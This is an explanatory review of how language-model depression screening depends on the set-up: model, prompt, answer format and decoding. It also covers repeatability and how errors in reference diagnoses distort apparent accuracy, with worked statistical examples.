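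### One set of interviews, 880 set-ups

*Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient* (Lin, 2026) reports this experiment on 189 English-language interviews with adults. An animated interviewer, controlled by a person in another room, asked the questions. Before the interview, each participant filled in the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about thoughts of death or self-harm. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 57 participants (30%) scored 10 or higher, the usual cut-off. PHQ-8 scores were the reference standard throughout.

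Lin combined every option in this list, which gives 11 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 880 set-ups:

- 11 downloadable models with 1 to 21 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).
- Two versions of the transcript: the participant's speech alone, or the whole conversation.
- Five instructions: complete the questionnaire for the participant, rate them as an experienced psychiatrist would, rate only symptoms they explicitly report, answer as if you were them, or use every cue, including tone.
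- Four kinds of answer: a rating for each symptom as a digit, as a letter from A to D, or as a letter with the order reversed, or else a single overall total.
- Two ways of turning the answer into a score.

The last choice arises because Lin recorded the probability that each model gave to each permitted answer, rather than having the models write out their answers. If a model gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 to scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the most likely score is 0, but the average weighted by probability is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1. If this happened for all eight symptoms, the total would be 0 using the most likely scores and 8 using the averages.

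No participant got the same verdict from all 880 set-ups. One person with a PHQ-8 score of 5, well below the cut-off, screened positive on half of them. Some set-ups were very poor, with AUCs as low as 0.34, which is worse than guessing. But when Lin kept only the 540 with an AUC of at least 0.70, two of them picked at random still disagreed about 40% of participants on average, compared with the 50% expected from two coin tosses.

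Stricter selection reduces the disagreement. The rate was 12% among the 75 set-ups whose AUC, sensitivity and specificity were all at least 0.70, though tests that are each right about most people can't disagree very often. The 31% rate among 44 set-ups that Lin chose for their sensible design rather than their results is more useful to a developer. Those set-ups all used the questionnaire or psychiatrist instruction, digits, summed symptoms and probability-weighted scores.

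### Equal AUCs, different decisions

The table uses two of the models to show how set-ups with similar accuracy can disagree so much. It compares each model's typical set-up (the one with the median AUC) for 100 people, 30 of whom have a PHQ-8 score of 10 or more. The last three rows are calculated from the numbers flagged and missed.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.80 |
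| People flagged | 24 | 80 |
| People above the cut-off missed | 14 | 1 |
| People below the cut-off flagged | 8 | 51 |
| Sensitivity | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Specificity | 0.89 | 0.27 |

A clinic using Qwen would miss nearly half of the people it was trying to identify, while one using Mistral would have to follow up most of its patients. The AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it depends only on how the scores rank patients. Adding five points to everyone's score would leave the AUC unchanged but move many more people past a cut-off of 10.

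The average amount by which a set-up over-rated the PHQ-8 accounted for 91% of the variation in the share of people it flagged. Near the middle of the range, set-ups flagged another 13 people per 100 for each extra point of over-rating. Lin points out that the relationship is partly built in, since both figures come from the same scores. It still means that a clinic can learn very little from a published AUC about how many patients a screener will flag at a fixed cut-off.

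### How much of a score comes from the patient

Lin also split the variation in scores into parts due to the participant, each choice in the set-up, and combinations of these. This analysis used the 330 set-ups that added up symptom ratings weighted by probability.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Stable differences between participants | 10.5% |
| Differences between participants that depend on the set-up | 21% |
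| Choice of model | 30.0% |
| Combination of model and answer format | 15.8% |
| Instruction | 7.7% |
| Answer format | 5.9% |
| Other combinations of set-up choices | 9% |

The first row shows how much participants differ in their average score across all the set-ups, and the third row shows how much models differ in their average score across all the participants. Changing the model therefore changed scores nearly three times as much as changing the participant, which is the basis for the paper's title.

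These shares depend on which models and people are in the study. A sample with more severe depression would raise the participants' share, and leaving out the weakest models might lower the models' share. When Lin left out each developer's models in turn, the ratio of the two shares ranged from 1.9 to 6.3.

Much of the variation between set-ups is also a constant shift in scores, which a clinic can correct. With the two transcript versions averaged, a single set-up had low reliability, at 0.11 for the score itself and 0.37 for the ranking alone. Averaging across all the models, instructions and symptom formats raised these to 0.55 and 0.85.

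The main results held in 86 further interviews from the same laboratory, which used an automated interviewer and automatic transcripts. Lin analysed these interviews once, using code fixed in advance. Set-ups with an AUC of at least 0.70 again disagreed on 40% of participants. Model choice accounted for 26.2% of the variation, and stable differences between participants accounted for 13.0%.

### Answer letters, instructions and software

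Some choices that changed decisions had no clinical meaning. The table gives the median share of participants whose result changed when Lin altered one choice and kept the others fixed. In the last column, every set-up flags its 57 highest scorers, so a person's result can change only if the ranking changes.

| Change | Cut-off of 10 | Same number flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A different model | 35% | 25% |
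| One overall total instead of summed symptoms | 24% | 15% |
| Unmentioned symptoms rated as absent | 21% | 14% |
| Answer letters reversed | 20% | 21% |
| Letters instead of digits | 13% | 15% |
| Whole conversation instead of the participant's speech | 11% | 17% |
| Psychiatrist instruction | 7% | 8% |

Reversing the letters, so that A stood for "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", changed the share of people flagged by a median of 21 percentage points and by as much as 85. Some models apparently tend to choose a particular letter or position regardless of its meaning. Using digits avoids much of this problem. For summed symptoms, the median AUC was 0.78 with digits, 0.71 with letters and 0.66 with reversed letters.

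Telling a model to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent is different, because it's a real decision about how to treat missing information. It lowered the median share flagged by 27 points. Every developer has to make this decision, and readers of a study need to know what the developer chose.

When Lin ran a compressed copy of Qwen2.5 7B with different software, a median of 21% of decisions changed. A supplier could therefore change a clinic's results through a routine software update, even if the instructions stayed the same.

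Two other studies found similar effects. In *Using Large Language Models to Measure Symptom Severity*, Chen, Horga and Escola (2025) had OpenAI's o3-mini rate interviews with people at high risk of schizophrenia. They noticed in early tests that seemingly harmless changes in wording could move the scores a lot. In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) found that models underestimated depression severity more often with Chinese prompts than with English ones. The pattern persisted with a different translation method, although its size varied between models.

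### High internal consistency without accuracy

Researchers often support a new scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who score high on one item also score high on the others. *Charting the course of depression care* (Ajele and Idemudia, 2025) pooled 60 studies of the PHQ-9 and found an average alpha of 0.86. Lin's set-ups had a median alpha of 0.91, so by this measure they look better than the PHQ-9.

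But alpha was almost unrelated to how accurate a set-up was. Its correlation with the AUC was 0.02 in the first set of interviews and −0.06 in the second. If all eight ratings follow one overall impression of a person, they will agree with each other whether or not the impression is right. That impression may also be of something other than depression. None of the 11 models typically gave scores that followed the PHQ-8 much more closely than they followed a scale of PTSD symptoms. The two scales correlated at 0.84 in this sample, so the study can't separate depression from PTSD or from general distress.

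Rewording the instructions was a better check. Set-ups whose scores stayed similar under other wordings tended to have higher AUCs, with a correlation of 0.71 in the first set of interviews and 0.67 in the second. This check helps identify bad set-ups but not the best one. In the new interviews, choosing each model's most stable set-up beat a plain default (the questionnaire's own wording, with digits) for only 5 of the 11 models.

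### Recalibration with 40 questionnaires

If most of the disagreement comes from a constant shift, a clinic could correct it by giving a rating scale to some of its own patients. Lin simulated this correction in four steps.

1. Draw 40 participants at random and use their PHQ-8 scores as labels.
2. Keep the set-ups that have an AUC of at least 0.70 among those 40.
3. For each set-up, choose the cut-off that flags about as many of the 40 as the PHQ-8 does.
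4. Apply the new cut-offs to everyone else, and repeat the whole process with 200 random draws.

Average accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement between set-ups fell from 40% to 20%. In the new interviews, accuracy rose from 59% to 75% and disagreement fell from 40% to 21%.

This is a large improvement on a poor starting point, but 75% accuracy is only slightly better than the 70% a test would achieve by classifying everyone as below the cut-off, since only 30% of participants were above it. The recalibrated set-ups had a median sensitivity of about 0.56 and a specificity of 0.84. Lin also tried cut-offs that identified at least 80% of the positive cases among the 40. That raised sensitivity to 0.78 but lowered accuracy to 68%, and disagreement was 27%.

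Moving a cut-off can't remove the remaining disagreement because it doesn't change how a set-up ranks people. Lin took the 57 highest scorers from each set-up that had probability-weighted scores and an AUC of at least 0.70. On average, about 30% of the people on one list, or around 17 of the 57, were missing from another. Two set-ups disagreed most often about people with PHQ-8 scores of 10 to 14 (27% of the time, compared with 9% for people who scored 4 or less).

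A correction may not carry over to another setting, either. Lin calculated each set-up's average over-rating in the first interviews and subtracted it from that set-up's scores in the new ones. The median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% of participants in the new interviews were above the cut-off. Reusing the adjusted cut-offs worked better, flagging 37%.

Better instructions might partly correct the scores without any local labels. In *ADAPTS* (2026), models ranked patients' symptoms much as experts did but scored them too high or too low, and adding clinicians' scoring conventions to the prompt brought the scores closer to the experts'. Lin's recalibration results are less certain than the main findings because the analysis was not in the original plan.

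### Whether larger models have the same problem

Lin tested fairly small models, partly because the dataset's licence prohibited sending transcripts to an outside company, and had them answer without reasoning first. Among these models, larger ones ranked people better, but the share of people flagged varied by tens of percentage points between set-ups, even for the largest.

Chen (2026), in *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought*, tested two much stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on 706 Reddit posts that earlier researchers had labelled for depression severity. The models either gave a severity label directly, reasoned in writing before giving one, or marked which of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms the post showed. In the third method, a program counted the symptoms and applied cut-offs fitted to 600 other labelled posts. The table shows how often the results matched the labels,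 and how many of the 56 posts labelled severe got a lower rating.

| Method | Claude, accuracy | Claude, severe posts missed | DeepSeek, accuracy | DeepSeek, severe posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.35 | 33 | 0.33 | 16 |
| Reasoning, then label | 0.60 | 41 | 0.66 | 42 |
| Symptoms marked and counted | 0.66 | 49 | 0.67 | 49 |

The same DeepSeek model missed 16, 42 or 49 posts labelled severe, depending on how the researcher asked. Chen reread 25 of the posts labelled severe using clinical criteria and found no depressive content in 13, so the labels are doubtful and the table is poor evidence about accuracy. However, the differences in missed posts are good evidence that the set-up still matters a great deal in larger models.

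Lin's oddest result may not apply to recent models, though. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that uses questionnaires to measure authoritarian attitudes in these models, found that reversing the order of the answers had only small effects. That task involved no patients, so it is weak evidence that answer order matters little in screening.

Lin's study is also limited because both sets of interviews followed one laboratory's protocol. With the PHQ-8 as the standard, no model could appear to do better than the questionnaire. Even without a standard, though, we know that when two set-ups give the same person opposite results, at least one is wrong. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we don't know whether psychiatrists would agree with each other more often than the set-ups did. In the German study with an actor, pairs of clinicians disagreed on more than a third of symptom ratings.

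### Repeating the same test

Even with a fixed set-up, a chat model can give different answers to the same text, because the software usually picks each word partly at random. When Chen ran the reasoning method twice on identical posts, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 105 of the 706 labels (15%) and DeepSeek changed 132 (19%). With symptom marking, Claude changed only 21 and DeepSeek 29. Agreement with the original labels barely changed between runs, so reporting only that figure would have hidden these differences. Symptom marking, the more repeatable method, also missed the most severe posts. These figures come from a single repeat, and neither model is among the strongest now available.

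Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, ran three small models three times each on transcripts of one- to two-minute recordings from 111 people in Scotland. They measured repeatability with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 when every run gives the same scores. With accurate transcripts, the ICC was about 0.9 for Phi-4, about 0.95 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.75 to 0.82 for Llama-3.1-8B. With automatic transcripts that got about one word in ten wrong, Llama's ICC fell below 0.4, while the other two barely changed. Gemma was the most repeatable, but its depression scores correlated less closely with a self-report scale (0.48) than Phi-4's did (0.56).

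The ICC can also be high even when many ratings change between runs. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* had models score written summaries of fictional patients five times. Every ICC was at least 0.88, but a version of kappa for repeated ratings ranged from 0.32 to 1.00. The ICC treats a one-point change as minor, whereas kappa counts it as a disagreement. Averaging several runs also hides changes between them. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026), the average of four runs had an ICC of nearly 1, although for some measures single runs of Gemini 2.5 Flash were much less repeatable than those of the older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

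For the PHQ-9, Ajele and Idemudia found an average test-retest reliability of 0.82 (95% confidence interval 0.74 to 0.90) across eight studies with 1,208 people, although the studies varied widely. *The Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9) as a tool to screen for depression*, a study of people with multiple sclerosis, reported a higher figure of 0.89, but this was for the average of three administrations. By the standard formula, it implies a reliability of about 0.89 / (3 − 2 × 0.89) = 0.73 for a single administration.

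Gemma's 0.95 measures something different from the PHQ-9 figures, all of which are lower. Those figures come from people who answered the questionnaire more than once, while Gemma received the same words each time. The equivalent test for the PHQ-9 would be to add up one completed form twice, which always gives the same total.

A fair comparison has to include both changes in people's answers and changes between runs of the model. Gu and colleagues found two-week reliabilities of 0.85 for the PHQ-9 and 0.66 for free text, but these reflect only changes in people's answers, because their model was frozen. If a chat model had an ICC of 0.90 on identical text and otherwise did as well as theirs, its two-week reliability would be about 0.66 × 0.90 = 0.59. On a scale with the PHQ-9's standard deviation of 7.1 in that sample, the typical difference between a person's two scores would be 7.1 × √(2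 × (1 − 0.59)) = 6.4 points, compared with 3.9 for the PHQ-9. A clinician following a patient would find it much harder to tell real improvement from noise with the chat model than with the PHQ-9.

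## Errors in the diagnoses used as the standard

Diagnoses can change when people are interviewed a second time, just as PHQ-9 scores can when people repeat the questionnaire. Every comparison of a screener with a rating scale therefore relies on diagnoses, some of which are wrong. These errors usually make a good test look worse than it is, but they can also make a poor test look better than a good one. Language models are especially likely to benefit because they can learn the errors in the diagnoses they are trained on.

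### Repeating a structured interview

Researchers often call the structured diagnostic interview the gold standard. *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders* (Xie, Nordgaard and colleagues, JAMA Network Open, May 2026) examined how often a second interview gives the same diagnosis as the first. The review pooled 46 studies with 8,146 participants and found an average kappa of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72).

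Reliability was higher for substance use disorders (0.72) than for other mental disorders (0.65). Among the other mental disorders, it ranged from 0.55 for psychotic disorders such as schizophrenia to 0.74 for bipolar disorders, with depressive and anxiety disorders in between. Laura Duncan, the senior researcher, suggests that interviews work better for conditions with clear behaviours or timelines than for those that depend on how people interpret their own experience.

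Gizmodo's *‘Gold Standard’ for Mental Health Diagnosis May Leave Patients Miscategorized, Study Finds* describes the 0.65 as repeat interviews matching about 65% of the time, but kappa isn't a percentage of matches. Suppose that each interview diagnoses 200 of 1,000 people with depression. Chance alone would produce 68% agreement, so a kappa of 0.65 means that the interviews agree on 0.68 + (0.65 × 0.32) = 89% of people. The picture is worse for the people who receive a diagnosis. If both interviews diagnose the same number of people, the share of first diagnoses that the second interview repeats is

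kappa + (1 − kappa) × prevalence = 0.65 + (0.35 × 0.20) = 0.72

So 56 of the 200 people would lose their diagnosis at the second interview, and 56 others would gain one.

Some people's condition may have changed between interviews, although the time between interviews did not explain why results differed across studies. High reliability wouldn't prove that the diagnoses were accurate, since repeated interviews can produce the same wrong diagnosis.

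Michael First, a psychiatrist who helped develop the SCID, objected to pooling different types of interview. An average over clinicians using their judgement and lay interviewers reading a script may describe neither method well. The studies varied widely, so 0.69 is a poor guide to any one interview's reliability. The differences between interviews are also a reason to doubt the standard. As seen with the PHQ-9, the MINI and other scripted interviews seem to produce extra diagnoses of depression, although *Comparison of Diagnostic Interviews for Major Depression* describes the earlier estimates of this effect as imprecise.

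### Diagnoses in routine care

Many datasets take their diagnosis labels from the medical records of routine care, where clinicians seldom use structured interviews. The best-known evidence on how well clinicians' diagnoses agree comes from the DSM-5 field trials, in which clinicians independently assessed the same patients. *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) lists the trials' kappas as 0.28 for depression and 0.20 for generalised anxiety disorder. By the formula above, if a fifth of patients had depression, a second clinician would repeat only 42% of the first clinician's depression diagnoses.

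The DSM-III trials, decades earlier, had reported kappas of 0.83 for affective disorders and 0.72 for anxiety. Part of the drop since then is probably because those figures are for broad categories, which clinicians agree on more easily than specific disorders. Boberg and colleagues also point out that standards have loosened. In the 1970s, the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the statistician Joseph Fleiss considered only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, whereas the DSM-5 researchers called 0.40 to 0.59 "good".

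Other studies compare routine diagnoses with those made by specialists or through structured interviews. Nöhles, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency and correlates of inaccurate psychiatric diagnoses in 401 adults*, cite two meta-analyses of agreement between routine and research diagnoses. The larger, with 38 studies and 15,967 people, found an average kappa of 0.27 across all disorders. The smaller, limited to psychiatric services, found 0.48. *Diagnostic Agreement between Physicians and a Consultation–Liaison Psychiatry Team* compares hospital doctors' diagnoses with those of the psychiatrists they referred patients to.

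| Comparison | Kappa, depression | Kappa, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Two clinicians, DSM-5 field trials | 0.28 | 0.20 (generalised anxiety disorder) |
| Routine diagnosis and structured interview, 38 studies | 0.14 (all affective disorders, including bipolar) | 0.29 (0.19 for generalised anxiety disorder) |
| Hospital doctor and psychiatrist | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Routine diagnosis and MINI, German inpatients | – | 0.17 |

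The last row comes from Nöhles and colleagues' own study of 401 inpatients at eight German university sites. All had a clinical diagnosis of moderate or severe depression, and nearly all had suicidal thoughts. The MINI gave 42 of them (10.5%) a different main diagnosis, most often bipolar disorder (19 people). That error rate is low, as one would expect with severe illness in teaching hospitals; earlier studies in psychiatric services failed to confirm between 25% and 55% of depression diagnoses. Because everyone in the German study already had a diagnosis of depression, it could not measure how often clinicians miss depression.

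The records were much less accurate for anxiety. Clinicians had recorded an anxiety disorder in only 29 of the 181 patients who had one according to the MINI, and in one patient who did not. Measured against the MINI, the clinical record had a sensitivity of 0.16 and a specificity above 0.99. The MINI tends to overdiagnose, so some of the 152 missed cases may not be real. But if a researcher used these records to build a group with depression and no anxiety, much of that group would probably have anxiety.

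Doctors still disagree when they have exactly the same information. Boberg and colleagues asked 1,038 doctors working in psychiatry in 19 countries to each diagnose two of nine written cases. Two doctors given the same case chose the same diagnosis about 55% of the time. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that works with many raters. Experienced doctors did not agree significantly more than beginners.

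In 66% of assessments, the doctors' answers matched the diagnosis that senior psychiatrists had settled on. The match was 88% for the depression case and 73% for the anxiety case, but only 37% to 54% for the three schizophrenia cases. The depression result, which comes from a single case, is probably too optimistic for a clinic, because real patients are less clear-cut than written cases and different doctors hear different things from them.

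### Labels in language-model studies

Most language-model research has used weaker labels than these. *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction* (Bleuze, Fort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 201 studies from 2019 to 2024 that used language models, mostly BERT and its relatives, to detect mental health conditions in real text. In 137 of them (68%), the researchers used a custom method to decide who had the condition or did not say how they decided. Some sorted people by keywords in their posts or by the forum they posted in.

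The other 64 studies mentioned a standard tool or classification, but a clinician did not necessarily assess anyone. The most common was a version of the PHQ, in 30 studies, and researchers sometimes used people's own scores as the labels. Only 17 of the 201 studies specified that trained clinicians had provided the labels. In 38 studies, the researchers questioned whether their own labels were valid.

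The organisers of eRisk, a series of research competitions, created their own depression labels for a widely used dataset. They searched Reddit for users who plainly stated that they had been diagnosed with depression, checked the results by hand, and found 137. The comparison group had 755 people, mostly random Reddit users, along with some who posted in the depression forum without mentioning a diagnosis.

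Nobody checked whether people in the comparison group were depressed. If 10% of them were, the dataset would label about 75 depressed people as healthy. A model trained on these labels also learns to recognise people who write openly about a diagnosis, and they may differ from other depressed people.

### The effect of label errors on apparent accuracy

To see how wrong labels affect a comparison, suppose a study includes 1,000 people, 200 of whom really have depression, and its diagnoses have a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90. The diagnoses correctly identify 140 of the 200 people with depression and miss 60. They also wrongly label 80 of the other 800 as depressed. The study therefore has 220 people labelled as depressed, 80 of them wrongly, and 780 labelled as not depressed, 60 of them wrongly.

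These values are realistic for a routine diagnosis. If two clinicians were each this accurate and made errors independently, their kappa would be 0.34, slightly higher than the 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 field trials.

Suppose everyone also completes a rating scale whose true sensitivity and specificity are both 0.85, and whose errors are independent of the label's. The scale is then equally likely to miss a person with depression whether or not the label missed them, and equally likely to flag a person without depression whether or not the label did.

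1. Of the 140 people correctly labelled as depressed, the scale flags 0.85 × 140 = 119.
2. Of the 80 people wrongly labelled as depressed, it flags 0.15 × 80 = 12. These are its ordinary false alarms.
3. The researchers see 119 + 12 = 131 people flagged out of 220, and report a sensitivity of 0.60.
4. Of the 780 people labelled as not depressed, the scale clears 0.85 × 720 = 612 who are well and 0.15 × 60 = 9 who are depressed. The researchers report a specificity of 621 / 780 = 0.80.

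The scale correctly gives a negative result for 68 of the 80 people who never had depression, but the researchers count all 68 as missed cases.

For the general rule, write Se and Sp for the test's true sensitivity and specificity. Let p be the share of people labelled as depressed who really are (here 140 / 220 = 0.636), and q the share of people labelled as not depressed who really are depressed (60 / 780 = 0.077). Then

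apparent sensitivity = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

apparent specificity = (1 − q) × Sp + q × (1 − Se)

Adding these together and subtracting 1 gives a simpler relation:

apparent Se + apparent Sp − 1 = (p − q) × (Se + Sp − 1)

The left side is 0 for a test that guesses and 1 for one that always matches the label. Label errors multiply a test's true value by p − q, which is 0.56 here, so the scale's 0.70 becomes 0.39. A perfect test would score only 0.56, with an apparent sensitivity of 0.64 and an apparent specificity of 0.92. The AUC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same factor, so a true AUC of 0.90 would appear as 0.72.

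The factor p − q depends on the label and the prevalence but not on the test. Label errors that are independent of the tests' errors therefore shrink every test's result by the same proportion. The better test still scores higher on this combined measure and on the AUC.

Prevalence has a large effect on the scale's apparent sensitivity. If only 50 of the 1,000 people had depression, the same label would correctly identify 35 of them and wrongly include 95 people without it. The scale would flag 44 of those 130 people, so its apparent sensitivity would be 0.34.

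Better labels reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. At a prevalence of 20%, an interview with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.96 would have a retest kappa of 0.65 if its errors on the two occasions were unrelated. Measured against that interview, the scale would appear to have a sensitivity of 0.74 and a specificity of 0.82.

The PHQ-9's published sensitivity and specificity, both 0.85, also come from comparisons with imperfect interviews. Its true accuracy could be higher. It could also be lower, because someone who plays down their symptoms may do so both on the form and in the interview, so that the two agree on the wrong answer.

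### Models that repeat the label's errors

Suppose a language model has learned to reproduce the label and agrees with it for 80% of people in every group, whether the label is right or wrong. Its apparent sensitivity and specificity are both 0.80, compared with 0.60 and 0.80 for the scale, so a study would report that the model performed better. The table shows the results for the 1,000 people.

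| Group | People | Flagged by scale | Flagged by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed, labelled depressed | 140 | 119 | 112 |
| Depressed, labelled not depressed | 60 | 51 | 12 |
| Not depressed, labelled depressed | 80 | 12 | 64 |
| Not depressed, labelled not depressed | 720 | 108 | 144 |

The model correctly identifies 112 + 12 = 124 of the 200 people with depression, for a true sensitivity of 0.62. It correctly rules out depression in 16 + 576 = 592 of the 800 people without it, for a true specificity of 0.74. The scale is better on both measures, at 0.85 for each.

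| | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity | True sensitivity | True specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Model | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

The model's apparent lead comes entirely from the 140 people with wrong labels. Among the 860 people with correct labels, the scale classifies about 731 correctly and the model about 688. Among the other 140, the model's answer matches the wrong label for 112 people, and the researchers count each match as correct. The scale's answer matches the wrong label for only 21, and the researchers count its correct answers for the other 119 as errors.

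The model could agree with the labels more often than the scale does without repeating this many errors. If it still agreed with 80% of the correct labels, it would need to repeat only 64 of the 140 errors (46%) to match the scale's overall agreement.

As with errors in PHQ-9 totals, a model can learn errors in diagnoses only if they correlate with something in the text. For example, if doctors tend to diagnose depression in tired patients and overlook it in cheerful ones, a model trained on their diagnoses can learn to do the same.

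Tonge and Adams (2026), in *Whose Truth Is Ground Truth?*, found signs of such patterns in the records of 644,387 patients at American community health centres. Doctors had recorded a depression diagnosis for only 44.5% of the patients who scored 26 or 27, the two highest possible scores on the PHQ-9. It is hard to score that high without serious symptoms of some kind, so doctors probably should have recorded a depression diagnosis for many of the others.

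Tonge and Adams then trained decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, on the same patient information with different labels. When the label was the doctor's diagnosis, the five most influential features were an anxiety diagnosis, having "White" recorded as race, being unmarried, smoking and being female. When the label was a PHQ-9 score of 26 or 27, age and blood pressure replaced race and sex in the top five.

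One plausible explanation is that the first model partly learned which patients doctors diagnose. Other research that Tonge and Adams cite found that doctors are less likely to diagnose mental health problems in Black patients than in white patients, and that differences in prevalence don't fully explain the gap. The evidence is indirect because all the trees were weak (AUCs of 0.62 to 0.64) and none used text. A language model given a patient's own words could learn the same patterns from age, background or way of speaking.

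If developers only prompt a model and don't train it on the study's labels, it can't have learned the labels' particular errors, but it can still make the same ones. If a patient tells both a psychiatrist and a chatbot that overwork is their only problem, both may miss the same depression. A model can also read the label in the text if participants mention their diagnosis, as some in the Alba study may have done.

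Shared errors can favour a rating scale too. If a doctor looks at a patient's PHQ-9 score before diagnosing them, any mistake in the score can carry over into the diagnosis, and the scale will look more accurate than it is.

### Expert diagnosis from all the evidence

One remedy is to replace the single diagnosis with a best-estimate diagnosis, in which several experts review everything known about a person. Spitzer proposed a version called LEAD (longitudinal, expert, all data), in which experts follow people over time instead of relying on one interview, and researchers combine the experts' judgements.

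Wiebel, Eijsbroek and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, published in September. They had followed people online for ten weeks in 2021. About half of the participants reported a diagnosis of depression or generalised anxiety disorder. For 212 participants, two or three experienced psychotherapists read a report containing the person's written answers, rating-scale scores, clinical history and an unstructured interview. The psychotherapists rated the person's need for support from 1 (none) to 5 (potential crisis), and the researchers averaged the ratings.

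The screener combined a frozen language model, which turned text into vectors, with a regression. It used three written answers, about mental health, suicidal thoughts and medical history, plus a few words describing depression. It was trained on ratings of 600 other people by psychology students, who had seen only written answers and basic facts such as age. The researchers pre-registered the final model before testing it on the 212 people.

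The screener's scores correlated with the psychotherapists' average rating at 0.82, which is high for answers that take about five minutes to write. Wiebel and colleagues note that this exceeds the 0.78 correlation between two individual psychotherapists, and suggest that the model captures a more stable signal than a single clinician does.

That comparison isn't like for like, because an average of two ratings contains less random error than either rating alone. The screener's correlations with the two psychotherapists separately were 0.77 and 0.73, both slightly below 0.78. Equivalently, a third psychotherapist who agreed with each of the others at 0.78 would be expected to correlate with their average at

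0.78 / √((1 + 0.78) / 2) = 0.83

So the screener did about as well as another psychotherapist would have, which is impressive but no evidence that it did better.

A similar problem affects the estimate of how well the screener would do if the psychotherapists' ratings had no error. Wiebel and colleagues divide 0.82 by the square root of 0.73, the agreement between single raters, and get 0.96, which they describe as an upper bound. But the reference standard was the average of two raters' scores, which by the standard formula has a reliability of (2 × 0.73) / (1 + 0.73) = 0.84. Using that value gives a corrected correlation of about 0.89.

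The study also shows how much the winner can depend on the information that the experts see.

| Reference standard | Correlation with screener | Correlation with PHQ-9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students, who saw written answers but no scale scores | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Psychotherapists, who saw both | 0.82 | 0.84 |

The screener does much better than the PHQ-9 when the raters have read only text, and the PHQ-9 does slightly better when they have also seen PHQ-9 scores. The students' ratings also favoured the screener because its developers had trained it to predict ratings of that kind. Wiebel and colleagues say that these differences reflect what each group of raters saw and do not show that either method is better. In a further analysis, the rating scales accounted for much of the difference between the students' and psychotherapists' ratings.

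Best-estimate diagnosis gains its accuracy from using all the evidence, but if that evidence includes the results of the tests under comparison, their errors can enter the standard. Researchers could hide both the PHQ-9 and the text analyzed by the language model from the experts, who would then have to rely on interviews, history and reports from relatives. The diagnosis might be less accurate, but neither test would have contributed to it.

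Best-estimate diagnosis is also expensive, and experts who review the same file still disagree. Wiebel and colleagues' study used ratings of need for support rather than of a disorder, so it can't show how well the screener detects DSM-5 depression.

### Statistical models without a perfect standard

If researchers know how accurate a label is, they can reverse the equations above to recover a test's true accuracy. For the scale in the example, dividing 0.39 by 0.56 gives back 0.70. The method assumes independent errors, so it fails for the model that copies the label, giving an impossible sensitivity of 1.19 when the true value is 0.62. Researchers would notice that error, but with milder copying the corrected figure could look reasonable and still be far too high.

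Researchers seldom know how accurate a label is, but they can try to estimate it with latent class analysis. This method treats the true diagnosis as unknown and works backwards from how often several imperfect tests agree. If each person has three yes-or-no results, from the label, the scale and the language model, there are eight possible patterns of results. The shares of the eight patterns must add up to 1, so the data provide seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: the prevalence, and the sensitivity and specificity of each test. If all the errors are independent, researchers can solve for all seven without treating any test as the truth. Two tests would not be enough, because they would provide only three numbers for five unknowns.

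The assumption of independence matters even more here. In the worked example, the model's results depend only on the label, so once the label is known, the model's answer adds no information about the scale's. The analysis is designed to find a hidden condition that makes the three tests independent of each other, and the label itself does this perfectly. With enough data, the analysis would therefore produce the same misleading figures that the researchers were trying to correct: 22% of people have depression, the label is never wrong, the scale's sensitivity and specificity are 0.60 and 0.80, and the model's are both 0.80.

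Researchers can add terms that allow the label and the model to share errors. With three tests, however, estimating the basic unknowns already uses all seven numbers, so researchers have to assume how much the errors overlap or take that figure from another study. A fourth measure, such as an interview with a relative, gives 15 numbers for nine basic unknowns, which leaves room to estimate some of the overlap. The fourth measure helps only if its errors are largely unrelated to the label's, and a relative who knows about the diagnosis may just repeat it.

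## Diagnoses that are out of date

A diagnosis can be correct when a clinician makes it and no longer apply when a researcher uses it. The PHQ-9 and the GAD-7 cover the last two weeks, while a diagnosis taken from a medical record or reported from memory may be years old. If the person has since recovered, a low PHQ-9 score is accurate, but a study that treats the old diagnosis as the truth will count it as a missed case. The same study will count a language model as correct if it flags that person because of signs of past illness.

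### Different time windows

Good studies of the PHQ-9 avoid out-of-date diagnoses. Negeri and colleagues accepted only studies that held the diagnostic interview within two weeks of the questionnaire. Self-reported diagnoses often have no time limit. Sanchez-Villegas, Schlatter and colleagues (2008), in *Validity of a self-reported diagnosis of depression among participants*, examined answers from university graduates in a long-running study who were asked whether a physician had ever diagnosed them with depression. Someone diagnosed after a single episode at 20 would still answer yes at 60.

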